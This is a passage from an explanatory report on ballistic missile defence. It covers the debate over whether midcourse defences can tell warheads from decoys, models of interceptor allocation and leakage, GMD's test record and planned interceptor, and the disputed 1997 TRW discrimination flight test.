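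The panel still wanted the agency to make countermeasures "difficult, costly, and uncertain" for the attacker. It also proposed that an independent body design countermeasures, simulate them against the defence and, where it seemed worthwhile, build them and fly them in intercept tests. When the summary became public in 2016, the Federation of American Scientists could not immediately tell whether the agency had acted on the recommendations.

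In 2025 the American Physical Society similarly concluded that effective countermeasures are probably widely available, and that GMD's current and planned sensors are poorly suited to complex ones. This is a more recent judgement about the defence, but it is not fully independent evidence about decoys, because the study cites the 2000 report for its claim that simple decoys can imitate a warhead's radar, infrared and visible signatures.

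### Would the decoys work?

Uzi Rubin, who had directed Israel's missile defence programme, wrote an early critique of the 2000 report. He circulated it informally, and most of what is public about it comes from a reply, *Response to Uzi Rubin’s “Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures”* (Dietz, Fetter and colleagues, 2000). According to the reply, Rubin's team checked some of the main calculations and found them correct, but he objected to the assumptions. He thought the countermeasures were easy to imagine but "far from 'simple'" to design, test and fit to a rudimentary missile. He also complained that the report allowed the attacker to keep inventing but assumed the defence would not change.

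Dietz and colleagues, who had all worked on the 2000 report, replied that simplicity is relative, because an attacker who can build an ICBM and a nuclear warhead has already solved harder problems and has engineers with the right experience. This seems to be a good argument that such a state could build a decoy, but a weaker one that the decoy would work the first time, since states that can build ICBMs still have many test failures.

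They answered the objection about the frozen defence by saying that major hardware changes take years and that the attacker would know about them in advance. Events have mostly supported this answer. In 2019 the Missile Defense Agency cancelled its most recent attempt to redesign the kill vehicle, and its next interceptor is not due until 2028.

The National Research Council raised a similar doubt about the decoys in 2012, warning against overstating how easily countermeasures that are possible in theory "can actually be made to work in practice". The United States and Britain had "mixed success" in developing reliable penetration aids during the Cold War, even though both had far more money and test experience than North Korea. The committee thought that an adversary could not be confident in its countermeasures without extensive tests, which the United States might observe and learn from.

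The strength of this objection depends on the strategy. The American Physical Society accepts that decoys built to look like warheads might need flight tests, but argues that a state could test anti-simulation balloons adequately on the ground, where nobody would see them. Dietz and colleagues had said much the same in 2000. Some risk would remain, because ground tests can't reproduce everything that happens when a missile releases its payload.

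Decoys that fail fairly often could still protect the warhead most of the time. If half of 20 decoys fail independently, ten good ones are left alongside the warhead, and a guess is right only one time in 11. A shared design flaw would hurt the attacker much more, because all the decoys would fail together. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a flaw that lets the defence pick out the warhead with certainty, and that the defence otherwise has to guess among 21 objects. Its chance of choosing correctly is then 0.3 + 0.7/21, or about 33 per cent, before counting any mechanical failures.

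The defence would also have to be able to recognise such a flaw. If all the empty balloons behave alike and the one holding the warhead does not, the defence might notice the difference without any reference data. This comparison fails if every object looks different. Accidents can also confuse a defence, as JASON noted of Iraqi missiles that broke up on re-entry in the 1991 Gulf War.

### What better sensors and more time could add

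The National Research Council thought the defence could do much better than GMD does. Its main idea was the shared map of the threat cloud described in the previous section. Its proposed system, GMD-E, included five additional X-band radars, most of them next to existing early-warning radars, and a heavier kill vehicle with a larger sensor.

In this design, an interceptor would also act as a scout, with its kill vehicle sending measurements back to the ground as it approached so that later interceptors could choose their target better. The committee expected many countermeasures that worked against the first interceptor to stop working by the time the next one arrived. To leave enough time for this, the defence would have to launch its first interceptor before it was confident which object was the warhead. The committee suspected that reluctance to launch this early was why GMD had ignored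 the idea.

This proposal fits the mathematics, since an additional sensor never reduces TV and gives a decoy more to match. The argument is strongest against decoys that have to imitate a bare warhead. When identical balloons enclose the warhead and the decoys, many of the external differences disappear, and another sensor that measures only the surface might help the defence very little.

The attacker can't easily hide that one of the balloons contains something heavy. The committee hoped to detect this from the object's wobble and from how quickly its temperature changes. The 2000 study considered both thermal behaviour and the mechanical interaction between a warhead and its balloon, and still concluded that the attacker could make the balloons indistinguishable. This seems to be the most important technical disagreement between the two sides. Resolving it would require measurements of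 realistic objects in space by the sensors the defence would use, and no such data is public.

The committee put its detailed reasoning in a classified appendix. It said the appendix concluded that an adequate solution to radar discrimination was possible. Coyle (2013), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that neither the committee nor a Defense Science Board study published a year earlier had explained how to achieve effective discrimination. Coyle, who later joined the American Physical Society's study group, acknowledged that neither had been asked to do so. His objection is a fair criticism of the public report, but outsiders can't tell whether the appendix answers it.

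The committee claimed only that its approach had "a reasonable chance" of keeping the United States generally ahead. It said there was "no static answer" to whether a defence can work against countermeasures, because that depends on how much each side spends and what it knows about the other.

The United States has not tried the full proposal, so nobody has shown whether it works. The Missile Defense Agency chose the longer-wavelength radar in Alaska instead of the network of X-band radars. The Pentagon also abandoned a similar radar planned for Hawaii, and interest appears to have shifted to sensors in space. According to the American Physical Society, the next interceptor will probably be better at receiving data from other sensors. It will also carry several kill vehicles, which will let it attack more objects but will not help identify the warhead among them.

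Work to connect the sensors has made some progress. In a June 2025 test, the Alaska radar tracked a target representing an ICBM and passed the data to GMD, which simulated an intercept, according to DOT&E. That is a step towards what JASON and the National Research Council wanted. The testers say the radar acquired, tracked and reported the target and the objects around it, but they do not claim that it picked out a warhead from realistic decoys. DOT&E also lists a "Discriminating Space Sensor" that is still in development. In 2012, the National Research Council recommended cancelling an earlier satellite system partly because its satellites would be too far away to provide useful discrimination data, a problem the new sensor will also have to overcome.

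### The Missile Defense Agency's case

The Missile Defense Agency relies mainly on its test record. In Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022), agency spokesman Robert Carver pointed to two tests since 2017 in which GMD had destroyed ICBM targets. He said that the targets had used countermeasures and that the interceptors had still identified the mock warheads. Officials and other supporters of missile defence have also long argued that outside critics rely on data that is old and, because of secrecy, inaccurate.

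The successful tests show that a kill vehicle can choose the right object in flight. How far this carries over to a real attack depends on how similar the objects were and how much the defence knew beforehand. If TV was close to 1 and the reference data were correct, success is strong evidence that the steering works but rather weak evidence that discrimination does. The same question applies to the agency's account of another test, quoted in The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked*, in which the floating X-band radar "discriminated the target" with improved software.

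The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, endorses GMD only against simple countermeasures, and that assessment has hardly changed since its January 2022 report. According to the American Physical Society, no GMD flight test had included complex countermeasures as of 2021. Lamb (2026) writes in *Golden Dome* that this still appears to be the case. Lamb chaired the Society's study, so the two assessments are not independent. In late 2025, a letter from Senator Markey's office also complained of "no realistic decoys", after the Missile Defense Agency had disputed a film's portrayal of GMD as little better than a coin toss.

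The secrecy argument could be right, since the agency may know of differences between warheads and decoys that outsiders have missed. But JASON had full access and still found that the tests often did not challenge the system's ability to discriminate. DOT&E, which also has access, reports that adversaries are developing threats faster than the agency can build test targets and computer models of them. It wants the agency to keep working on targets with adjustable properties, so that testers can quickly explore many variations. This would partly address the problem of outdated reference data by showing how quickly performance falls as the threat departs from what the defence expects.

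### Avoiding the choice

The defence could try to avoid discrimination by destroying the missile during its boost phase, before it releases any warheads or decoys. This is one aim of Golden Dome, the layered defence with interceptors in space that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Lamb estimates that it would take about 6,000 interceptors in orbit to have one in position to attack a single solid-fuelled missile launched from anywhere. An attacker could also launch decoy rockets, which the defence would have to distinguish from real missiles.

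Some people have therefore suggested using the space-based interceptors against warheads in midcourse. Lamb replies that this brings back all the problems that made boost-phase defence attractive. This seems right about the objects themselves, since moving the interceptor does not make a balloon look any less like the objects around it. A closer or differently placed sensor might detect something new, but that is an argument for better sensors, wherever the interceptors are. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* also says that telling warheads from decoys "remains unsolved".

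The defence could also learn what an object was by hitting it. Destroying a heavy warhead should produce a different flash from destroying an empty balloon, so the defence could use the flash to decide whether to keep shooting. The United States has put simple infrared detectors on commercial satellites to observe such flashes. The American Physical Society thinks that they might distinguish a warhead from a light balloon, but is less sure that they could distinguish a warhead from a piece of a rocket. Each observation also uses up an interceptor.

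Peters (2026) supports Golden Dome but expects that North Korean or Iranian countermeasures may eventually be as sophisticated as Russia's or China's. *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which he wrote for the Heritage Foundation, treats this as a reason to build more defences. He argues that an adversary who doubts that a small attack will succeed is less likely to try one, so a defence can be useful even if it only seems able to defeat the attack. This is close to JASON's aim of making countermeasures uncertain, and the classifier doesn't have to be nearly as reliable. But it requires the adversary to doubt its own decoys, and a state that has tested its disguise on the ground may have fewer doubts than Washington hopes.

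## What classification errors cost the defence

A kill vehicle can hit only one object, but the defence can fire at several objects in the threat cloud, or several times at the same one, until it runs out of interceptors. Someone has to decide which objects to shoot at and how many interceptors to fire at each. In missile defence, a false alarm wastes interceptors, while a warhead that gets through may destroy a city. In launch warning, a false alarm can be catastrophic too.

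### From a score to a decision to fire

The simplest way to turn the classifier's scores into firing decisions is to fire at every object that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer warheads through but wastes more interceptors on decoys.

Weiner and Rocklin (1994), in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, worked out this trade-off at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre that has worked on missile defence since the early 1960s. For an attack with M warheads and N decoys, the expected number of objects that the defence fires at is

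I = M(1 − P_L) + N × P_FA,

where P_L is the probability that a warhead scores below the threshold and P_FA is the probability that a decoy scores above it. The table applies this formula to one warhead and ten decoys, assuming bell curves of equal width. The K factor is the separation between the two classes in standard deviations, as before.

| Chance of missing the warhead | Objects fired at, K = 3 | Objects fired at, K = 2 | Objects fired at, K = 1 |
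|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 16% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2.3% | 2.6 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 6.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 |

At a K factor of 3, the defence can cut leakage to 2.3 per cent by firing at two or three of the 11 objects. At a K factor of 1, it has to fire at nine for the same leakage, so the classifier lets it leave only two alone.

A defence that can measure every object before firing can rank them, as Silberman's classifier does, and fire at as many of the highest-ranked as it has interceptors for. In an example with two warheads, four decoys and two interceptors, Weiner and Rocklin found that this always worked better than judging objects one at a time as they arrived. GMD can do this only in part, because it must launch its interceptors well before their own infrared sensors can detect the threat cloud.

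A radar may also not have time to measure every object carefully. If it can measure only five of 11 objects, the defence should fire first at the measured objects that look like warheads, then at random among the unmeasured ones, and last at the measured objects that look like decoys. Weiner and Rocklin preferred to check every object with a cruder sensor first and send only the doubtful ones to the precise sensor. They tried this using a crude sensor with a K factor of 1 and a precise sensor with a K factor of 3 that could handle only three objects. When interceptors were scarce, the combination did far better than either sensor alone.

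### A game between attacker and defender

The attacker chooses how many decoys to send, so Weiner and Rocklin treat the problem as a game with three moves. The defence first chooses how many interceptors to build and the K factor of its sensor. The attacker, who knows the number of interceptors and perhaps the K factor, then chooses a mix of warheads and decoys. Finally, the defence observes the attack and sets the best threshold it can. The attacker looks for the mix that gets the most warheads through against that threshold.

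Decoys take up room that the attacker could have used for warheads. If R decoys fit in the place of one warhead, and the missiles could carry M₀ warheads with no decoys, the attacker's choice has to satisfy

M + N/R = M₀.

In one example, the attacker can carry ten warheads and can replace any of them with ten decoys. The defence has a K factor of 3 and interceptors that never miss. Against eight interceptors, the attacker does best with no decoys, because two of the ten warheads are certain to get through. Against ten or more, an attack without decoys would fail completely, so the attacker has to use some. By Weiner and Rocklin's simplified formula, the best attack against ten interceptors keeps eight or nine warheads and gets about 0.3 of a warhead through on average. Against 12 interceptors, it keeps six or seven and gets about 0.14 through.

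A strong enough defence can also make decoys pointless. In a two-layer example with K factors of 2.56 and 4, the defence had one midcourse interceptor for each warhead that the attacker could carry, and a tenth as many terminal interceptors. The attacker did best by replacing 18 per cent of the warheads with decoys, which gave an overall leakage of 1 per cent. Once the defence had more than about 1.6 midcourse interceptors per warhead, the attacker did best by using only warheads. On this analysis, discrimination only has to be good enough that a decoy helps the attacker less than the fraction of a warhead given up to carry it.

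This is a good argument for the defence if its assumptions hold. The examples assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width, that the defence knows those curves well enough to choose the right threshold, and that the attacker gives up one warhead for every ten decoys. Weiner and Rocklin expected heavy decoys to match a warhead well and light ones to match it poorly, so an attacker would struggle to field decoys that were both numerous and convincing. The critics in the previous section disagree, because they think an attacker could use many empty balloons that are light but hard to tell from a balloon with a warhead inside. Weiner and Rocklin mention anti-simulation, but their examples still use the ten-to-one ratio.

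How much leakage is acceptable also depends on what the defence is protecting. An average of 0.14 warheads getting through might be acceptable for a field of missile silos, where some losses are tolerable, but it would be terrible for a city.

### How far 44 interceptors go

According to the American Physical Society study, GMD's interceptors are unreliable enough that the defence would fire four or five at each object it could not rule out as a warhead. Its 44 interceptors would cover 11 objects at four each, or eight at five each.

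The larger of the two attacks the Society considers is ten North Korean missiles launched in quick succession. If each carried one warhead and the defence identified all ten warheads perfectly, firing four interceptors at each would take 40. If the defence also had to shoot at each missile's spent final stage, it would need 80 interceptors for 20 targets. A single missile with one warhead and 20 convincing decoys would require 84.

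The defence could make its interceptors last longer by firing fewer at each object, but each warhead would then be more likely to survive. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, called the system a "very limited" single-layer defence, designed against a small attack from North Korea.

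### When every shot shares the same mistake

GMD's record of 11 successes in 20 intercept tests suggests a success rate of 0.55 per interceptor. The figure is only illustrative, because the interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle with different test records, and a real attack would differ from the tests. If each interceptor works or fails independently of the others, four fired at the same target all miss with probability 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, so at least one hits about 96 per cent of the time.

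As an earlier example showed, extra shots cannot repair a wrong choice of target. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one mistake defeats all the shots together. If, again only for illustration, the defence aims all four at the wrong object half the time, the chance of destroying the warhead falls to 0.5 × 0.96, or about 48 per cent, and a fifth interceptor raises it only to 49. In general, if q is the probability of choosing the right object, p the reliability of each interceptor and n the number fired, the chance of success is

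q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

When two objects look equally likely to be the warhead, a defence with four interceptors should fire two at each. This gives it about an 80 per cent chance of destroying the warhead, compared with 48 per cent if it fires all four at one object. But it will split its shots only if it knows that the identification is uncertain. A classifier with the wrong reference data can assign high confidence to the wrong object, and the defence would then see no reason to split them. It therefore matters whether the classifier's confidence is justified, as well as how often its first choice is right.

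Hardware can have common-cause failures too, and the test record may not reveal them. For example, some condition might trigger a design flaw that makes every interceptor fail in 30 per cent of engagements, while each interceptor works 79 per cent of the time in the rest. A single interceptor would then succeed about 55 per cent of the time, as in the tests, but four together would succeed only about 70 per cent of the time, instead of the 96 per cent expected if failures were independent. Tests that fire one interceptor at a time can't distinguish common-cause failures from independent ones. According to the American Physical Society, GMD has fired a salvo in only one test, and that salvo had two interceptors.

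In a layered defence, two layers that each let through 10 per cent of warheads will together let through only 1 per cent if they fail independently, as Weiner and Rocklin point out. But if both layers rely on the same mistaken description of the warhead, the second may miss most of what the first missed.

### Shoot, look, shoot

The defence could use shoot-look-shoot, firing one interceptor, checking the result, and firing again only if the target survived, instead of firing four at once. If each interceptor has a reliability of 0.55 and the defence makes at most four attempts per object, this gives the same 96 per cent chance of success but uses only about 1.7 interceptors per object on average. The 44 interceptors would then cover about 25 objects instead of 11.

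Shoot-look-shoot saves interceptors but takes time, because each new interceptor has to wait for the result of the last one and then fly to the target. The defence also spends part of midcourse tracking the threat cloud before it fires. Weiner and Rocklin therefore favour a salvo when time is short, and shoot-look-shoot when interceptors are scarce and there is time to check each result. The American Physical Society reports that GMD has never tested shoot-look-shoot.

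The "look" is known as kill assessment. If the defence thinks a destroyed object has survived, it wastes an interceptor, and if it thinks a surviving warhead has been destroyed, it stops shooting. In the same example, if the defence mistakes one miss in ten for a hit, the chance of destroying the warhead within four attempts falls from 96 to 90 per cent.

Decoys make kill assessment harder, because the defence also needs to know what it hit. If one warhead travels with 20 decoys that look the same, a defence that can recognise a destroyed warhead will on average have to destroy 11 objects before it can stop, which takes about 20 interceptors at a reliability of 0.55. A defence that can tell only that it hit something has to destroy all 21 objects, which takes about 38 interceptors. If it stopped at the first hit, it would leave the warhead intact 20 times out of 21. Even a defence that can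 recognise a destroyed warhead would need far more rounds of shooting than it has time for, so it would have to fire at many objects at once and would lose much of the saving in interceptors.

The flash detectors on commercial satellites don't yet solve this problem. The 22 sensor packages each have three single-pixel detectors and cannot track anything. The American Physical Society notes that they were not designed to tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed decoy. It also cites a 2017 GAO report that missile defence commanders did not consider the system proven. If improved sensors could identify what an interceptor had hit, shoot-look-shoot would become much more useful against a few decoys, though still not against many.

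### Several kill vehicles on one interceptor

GMD's planned Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles. It will first add to the present interceptors and eventually replace them. According to GAO's *Next Generation Interceptor Program Should Take Steps to Reduce Risk* (2024), the Pentagon's cost estimate covers an initial 20 production interceptors. The number of kill vehicles on each is not public, but if it were three, the 20 would carry 60. Together with the existing 44, that would make 104 shots, enough to fire four at each of 26 objects instead of 11.

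Putting several kill vehicles on one interceptor helps when the defence has narrowed the cloud to a few candidates, because one interceptor could attack all of them. The defence also needs fewer interceptors to hedge between two objects that look alike. But kill vehicles on the same rocket are not fully independent shots, because the defence loses them all if the rocket fails. It would therefore do better to send kill vehicles from different rockets at each object. Kill vehicles from one interceptor will also probably arrive close together, which leaves little time to learn from the first impact before the next.

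The attacker can respond by adding decoys. In the invented case above, three missiles with ten convincing decoys each would present 33 objects, more than the enlarged stock could cover at four shots each. The Pentagon's cost office expected the 20 interceptors and additional test models to cost more than $17 billion to develop, build and operate. Extra balloon decoys would presumably cost the attacker far less, provided they worked.

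The new interceptor is also late. The Missile Defense Agency chose Lockheed Martin to build it in April 2024 and aimed for a first operational capability by the last quarter of fiscal year 2028. Defense News (2025) reported that a year later the agency's director expected a delay of 18 months or more, mainly because of trouble with the solid rocket motor. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that the second-stage motor had passed a test firing in a vacuum chamber, and gave 2030 as the target for fielding. According to Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026), the company expected to complete the main design review by the end of the year, but the agency's director had reported problems with some of the sensors.

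Even the new date may be optimistic. The original plan required three successful intercept tests within two years before production, and GAO found that GMD had never achieved more than two in that length of time. GAO also objected that the agency planned to base key decisions on simulations that did not fully represent how the military intends to use the interceptor. Those simulations could therefore poorly predict how many objects the interceptor would cover in a real attack.

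## The 1997 flight test and the dispute over its software

Outsiders rarely see how a discrimination classifier was checked against a real flight. The best-documented public case is a US test of June 1997, after which the contractor TRW reported that its software had picked a mock warhead out of a group of decoys. An engineer's existing lawsuit against TRW and a criminal investigation both expanded to include this claim. It also led to two GAO reports and a dispute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lasted until 2007, but neither these nor the legal cases established whether the claim was true.

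### Nine objects and one sensor

In 1997 two companies were competing to build the kill vehicle for the programme that became GMD. Boeing led one team, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the discrimination software. On 24 June, in Integrated Flight Test 1A, a rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor into space to observe a cluster of objects while flying past them. According to GAO, the cluster consisted of a mock warhead and eight decoys (three lightweight replicas and five balloons). The test did not include an intercept attempt.

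Officials regarded the flight as an experiment. They added a test of the software to its objectives just before the launch, although the tools for processing the data were not ready. Boeing processed the signals on the ground afterwards, and one of its engineers tracked the objects by hand. TRW then ran its software on the signals and reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

Even taken at face value, one correct choice is limited evidence. A program that ranked nine objects at random would put the warhead first about 11 per cent of the time. If analysts tried three independent versions of such a program and reported the best result, the chance would rise to 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30 per cent. Nobody has shown that TRW did this, and different analyses of one flight would not be fully independent. But a success is less convincing if analysts could adjust the analysis after seeing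 the results, so it matters who chose the signals and the reference data, and when.

### A warm and noisy sensor

The sensor's detectors have to be very cold, because heat adds noise to their signals. During the flight an obstruction reduced the flow of cooling gas, so the detectors ran 20 to 30 per cent warmer than intended. The power supply added electrical noise that looked like objects. Boeing knew about both problems before the launch but had expected the sensor to perform better than it did. The rate of false detections was more than 200 times Boeing's limit.

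GAO hired specialists at Utah State University to work out how much the heat mattered. They concluded that the heat had reduced the detection range by only about 7 per cent, and that the power supply had caused most of the false detections. But the heat had also made brightness measurements less precise, especially in one of the sensor's two infrared bands. The specialists did not evaluate discrimination, but this loss of precision may have harmed the classifier more than the lost range did, because the classifier calculated its features from those measurements.

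Tracking by hand also avoided a problem the software would have in combat. According to GAO, so many false detections could overwhelm a fully automatic tracking program. At best, the test showed that the software could rank objects after a person had worked out which signals belonged to which object.

### Choosing which seconds to analyse

The sensor collected signals for about 54 seconds, and TRW based its claim on roughly a third of that data. *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007), a study for the Pentagon, puts that portion at 17 seconds.

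TRW had a reasonable explanation for leaving out the early part. The detectors' temperature was fluctuating and signals kept disappearing, and each time the software would have dropped its tracks and started again.

The explanations for leaving out the last seconds of data are less satisfactory. Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired in 1996, alleged that the company had cut those seconds because the software had chosen a decoy. The Phase One Engineering Team, a panel of government-funded scientists that reviewed the software, said that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped several seconds before that. Boeing said instead that the images had started to streak as the sensor flew past the objects. A kill vehicle would not have this problem, because it would be heading towards them. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all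 the signals without streaks.

In April 1998 the contractors published results for several more seconds. During that time the software began to rank one decoy higher than before, although the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not tell whether a longer analysis would have ranked another object first. Godfrey later concluded that about seven seconds after the original period were usable, and that the warhead stayed first for all of them. Some critics thought that as many as 11 seconds were usable, and that by the end of them the software would have chosen the decoy.

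Two members of the review team argued that the extra seconds did not matter, because a kill vehicle would have selected its target by then. This is a fair point about combat, but a weak reason to leave those seconds out of a validation, since the software seemed most likely to fail during them. TRW officials told GAO that a newer version of the software had chosen the warhead from an expanded set of signals, but GAO found no such analysis in the report TRW issued soon afterwards. The contractors could have avoided much of this argument by setting a rule for excluding data before anyone saw the rankings.

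### Changing the reference data

TRW produced its reference data by running 1,000 simulations of how the objects should look to the sensor. It later disclosed that it had cut the reference data to match the signals it had kept. This was probably necessary, because the software compares each signal with the reference data for the same moment of the flight.

Other changes are harder to assess. TRW represented the expected features of each object as an ellipse, much as Silberman did, and the ellipses changed twice between the first results and the final report. In the first change, several ellipses moved and tilted. TRW blamed an error in the part of the software that filled gaps in noisy signals, which had affected the simulations. Godfrey found this mostly plausible but could not see how the error explained the direction in which some ellipses tilted. The review team had not repeated the simulations,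 which was the only way to settle the question.

In the second change, all the ellipses shrank by a factor of about 2.5. TRW correctly attributed this to a scaling error in the earlier report. The underlying simulation results were the same in both versions and fitted the smaller ellipses. A change like this can make a classifier look much better. If two classes are one standard deviation apart and their spread shrinks by a factor of 2.5, they become 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the error with a fixed boundary falls from 31 to about 11 per cent.

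By December 1997, TRW had also changed the model that generated the reference data. The contractors worried that the object whose rank had risen near the end of the flight might come first in a later test. With the revised model, the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. Correcting a model after an experiment is normal, but engineers then need another flight to find out whether the correction works on anything new.

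### What the contractors disclosed, and when

GAO found that the contractors had disclosed the main results and limitations in writing, but over more than seven months.

| Date | Document | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | Briefing charts | The software had distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
| 22 August 1997 | Full report | The sensor had performed well overall, despite poor cooling, a noisy power supply and many false detections |
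| 11 December 1997 | Briefing charts | Detection and calibration had been worse than expected, the software had little confidence about two objects, another object had risen in the ranking, and TRW had changed the reference model |
| 1 April 1998 | Revised addendum | TRW had used about a third of the signals and matching reference data, and the gap-filling software had not worked as designed |

Officials in the office that managed the contract said the contractors had told them in late August 1997 about all the problems. Neither side could give GAO any record of those conversations. The contractors prepared the April addendum in response to questions from that office, its technical adviser and criminal investigators, so they were under some pressure when they put in writing that TRW had used only a third of the signals.

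In their August report, the contractors also described the test as a "success" and the sensor's performance as "excellent" without defining either word. Boeing told GAO that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data at such temperatures, but that does not show that the measurements were good enough to tell a warhead from a decoy.

Boeing also reported that the sensor had detected the targets at 107 per cent of the required range. Its own specification required the sensor to reach the required range while keeping false detections below a set limit, but the sensor had far exceeded that limit. Boeing's chief scientist later acknowledged that the test was not a suitable way to assess whether the sensor could meet the specification.

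GAO judged that the reports together gave the contract office enough information to understand the test. The office's deputy manager said it had not told others in the Pentagon about the problems, because it was responsible for the Boeing contract. The office considered the problems typical of an early test and easy to correct.

### Schwartz and the Kalman filter

Schwartz's first complaint concerned different software and came before the flight. TRW had hired her in September 1995, and she helped to evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, a planned addition to the discrimination software. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of something it cannot measure directly. It uses the estimate to predict the next reading, then corrects itself according to how wrong the prediction was:

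new estimate = predicted value + g × (actual reading − predicted reading).

The weight g is smaller when the readings are noisier. TRW hoped to use the method to extract additional features from an object's changing brightness. Extended versions can handle more complicated signals, but they may converge on a wrong answer if the first guess is poor.

In February 1996 Schwartz told TRW that the filter had failed to extract features from various objects an enemy might release, and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. She later also alleged that TRW had misled the Pentagon about its basic discrimination software and misreported the flight test.

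TRW removed the filter in October 1996, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it, so the filter played no part in the flight test. Nichols Research, a company that advised the contract office, tested its own version of the filter that year, and the results partly supported Schwartz. Nichols found that the filter needed a lot of advance knowledge about the signal, was sensitive to noise and seemed unlikely to improve discrimination.

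Nichols had pieced that version together from documents, without speaking to TRW's engineers. After talking to them, Nichols tested a revised version in 1998 that performed well against the simple threats expected in the near future. The main change was to run the signals through several preliminary filters instead of one, although Nichols did not fully understand why this helped. The Phase One Engineering Team got its own version to work on one simulated signal and one from the flight, but warned that it needed good initial knowledge. Neither group tested whether the filter would help the software choose the right object.

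### Two favourable reviews

Nichols also tested the basic discrimination software, this time using TRW's actual code. The software met Boeing's requirements in 45 of 48 simulated cases. But in every case, Nichols gave the software the exact features that the warhead and decoys would display. Nichols also did not test it against decoys as numerous and varied as those in the 1997 flight, because Boeing's contract required the software to handle only a simpler threat. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the software would work in a real attack.

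The criminal investigator on Schwartz's case doubted that Nichols could be objective about a programme it was helping to run. At his request, the missile defence office commissioned a second review from the Phase One Engineering Team. The five scientists on the review came from the Aerospace Corporation, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Officials planned for it to take one to two months, but it took about eight.

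The team built its own version of the software's main functions. It extracted two features from each signal, derived reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations, and wrote a program to rank the objects. It got essentially the same results as TRW. In January 1999 it reported that the software was well designed and worked properly but needed some refinement to make it more robust.

This is good evidence that TRW had reported its calculation accurately, but the team had relied on the contractors for its inputs. Boeing and TRW had processed the signals, which covered the same third of the data, and TRW had run the simulations. If there was a mistake in that work, the team would probably have reproduced it. A member told GAO that using the contractors' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data or using inappropriate reference data. That defends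 the team against a charge of carelessness but doesn't make its check more independent.

The team's more detailed findings were less favourable. The team called the software fragile because it was unlikely to work well if the real signals did not closely match the reference data. It also found that the gap-filling software could do more harm than good, and that TRW could use only a few of the features it had proposed. Godfrey later thought that the overall verdict was generous given these concerns, and that the team should have mentioned the sensor's faults.

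The team also predicted that the software would choose correctly in the third flight test, Boeing's first planned attempt at an interception, if the objects deployed as expected. Not all the objects had done so in the 1997 flight, when one balloon only partly inflated and one of the replicas moved unexpectedly. The team was confident partly because the sensor had already observed the proposed targets in 1997, so TRW could use those measurements to improve the reference data. A defender would not normally have such measurements of an enemy's targets before an attack.

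### How the lawsuit ended

In March 1999 the Justice Department declined to take over Schwartz's case, relying mainly on the two reviews. It also considered a letter in which the Army command responsible for the contract said that TRW's bills were not false claims. The command cited the same reviews and pointed out that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's "best efforts". A company could meet that standard with software that did not work, so the department's decision was not a finding that TRW's claim about its software was correct.

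The criminal investigation closed five months later without charges, although the lead investigator still believed that TRW had misrepresented its software. His agency recommended that a second independent team check the review, but the director of the missile defence programme replied that the matter had been studied enough.

Schwartz continued her lawsuit without the Justice Department. In 2003, Congressman Howard Berman and Senator Grassley wrote to Attorney General Ashcroft to warn him against misusing the state secrets privilege in her case (Office of Congressman Howard Berman, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003). The court dismissed the lawsuit that year, partly because the Pentagon had invoked the privilege and refused to provide classified documents. Schwartz also sued Raytheon, Boeing's rival for the kill vehicle. The Ninth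 Circuit upheld the dismissal of that case on similar grounds in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005).

### Postol's analysis and the GAO reports

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had worked on the 2000 countermeasures study, analysed the flight himself after learning of Schwartz's claims. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the contractors had misrepresented the test. He argued that the objects did not differ in any way that the sensor could use to identify the warhead, and that the review team had chosen a period when the warhead happened to look bright. He also accused the programme of tampering with the data, including by removing the partly inflated balloon because it looked too much like a warhead.

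Investigations have cast doubt on some of these claims. The FBI called the allegation of altered data "unfounded", but treated the question of whether the system could tell warheads from decoys as a scientific dispute. Postol had also argued that the review team's Kalman filter could not have found a regular oscillation in the flight data because there was none. Godfrey's investigation found one, though it was not obvious in the figures Postol apparently had.

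His broadest claim, that the objects were indistinguishable, is still unresolved. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably do differ in the infrared, but that engineers may not fully understand or be able to predict the differences. If he is right, the signal might have contained those differences even though the reference data lacked what the software needed to recognise them.

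GAO published two overlapping reports, GAO-02-124 and GAO-02-125, in February 2002 at the request of members of Congress. It neither confirmed nor refuted TRW's claim that the software had worked. It did not have the engineers and computers to repeat the analysis, and said that it "cannot attest to the accuracy of TRW's discrimination claims".

GAO found that the contractors had eventually disclosed the main limitations, but people on both sides read more into its reports than that. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* that, according to GAO, the prototype could not distinguish a mock warhead from decoys. TRW said GAO had found that it had neither withheld nor manipulated key data.

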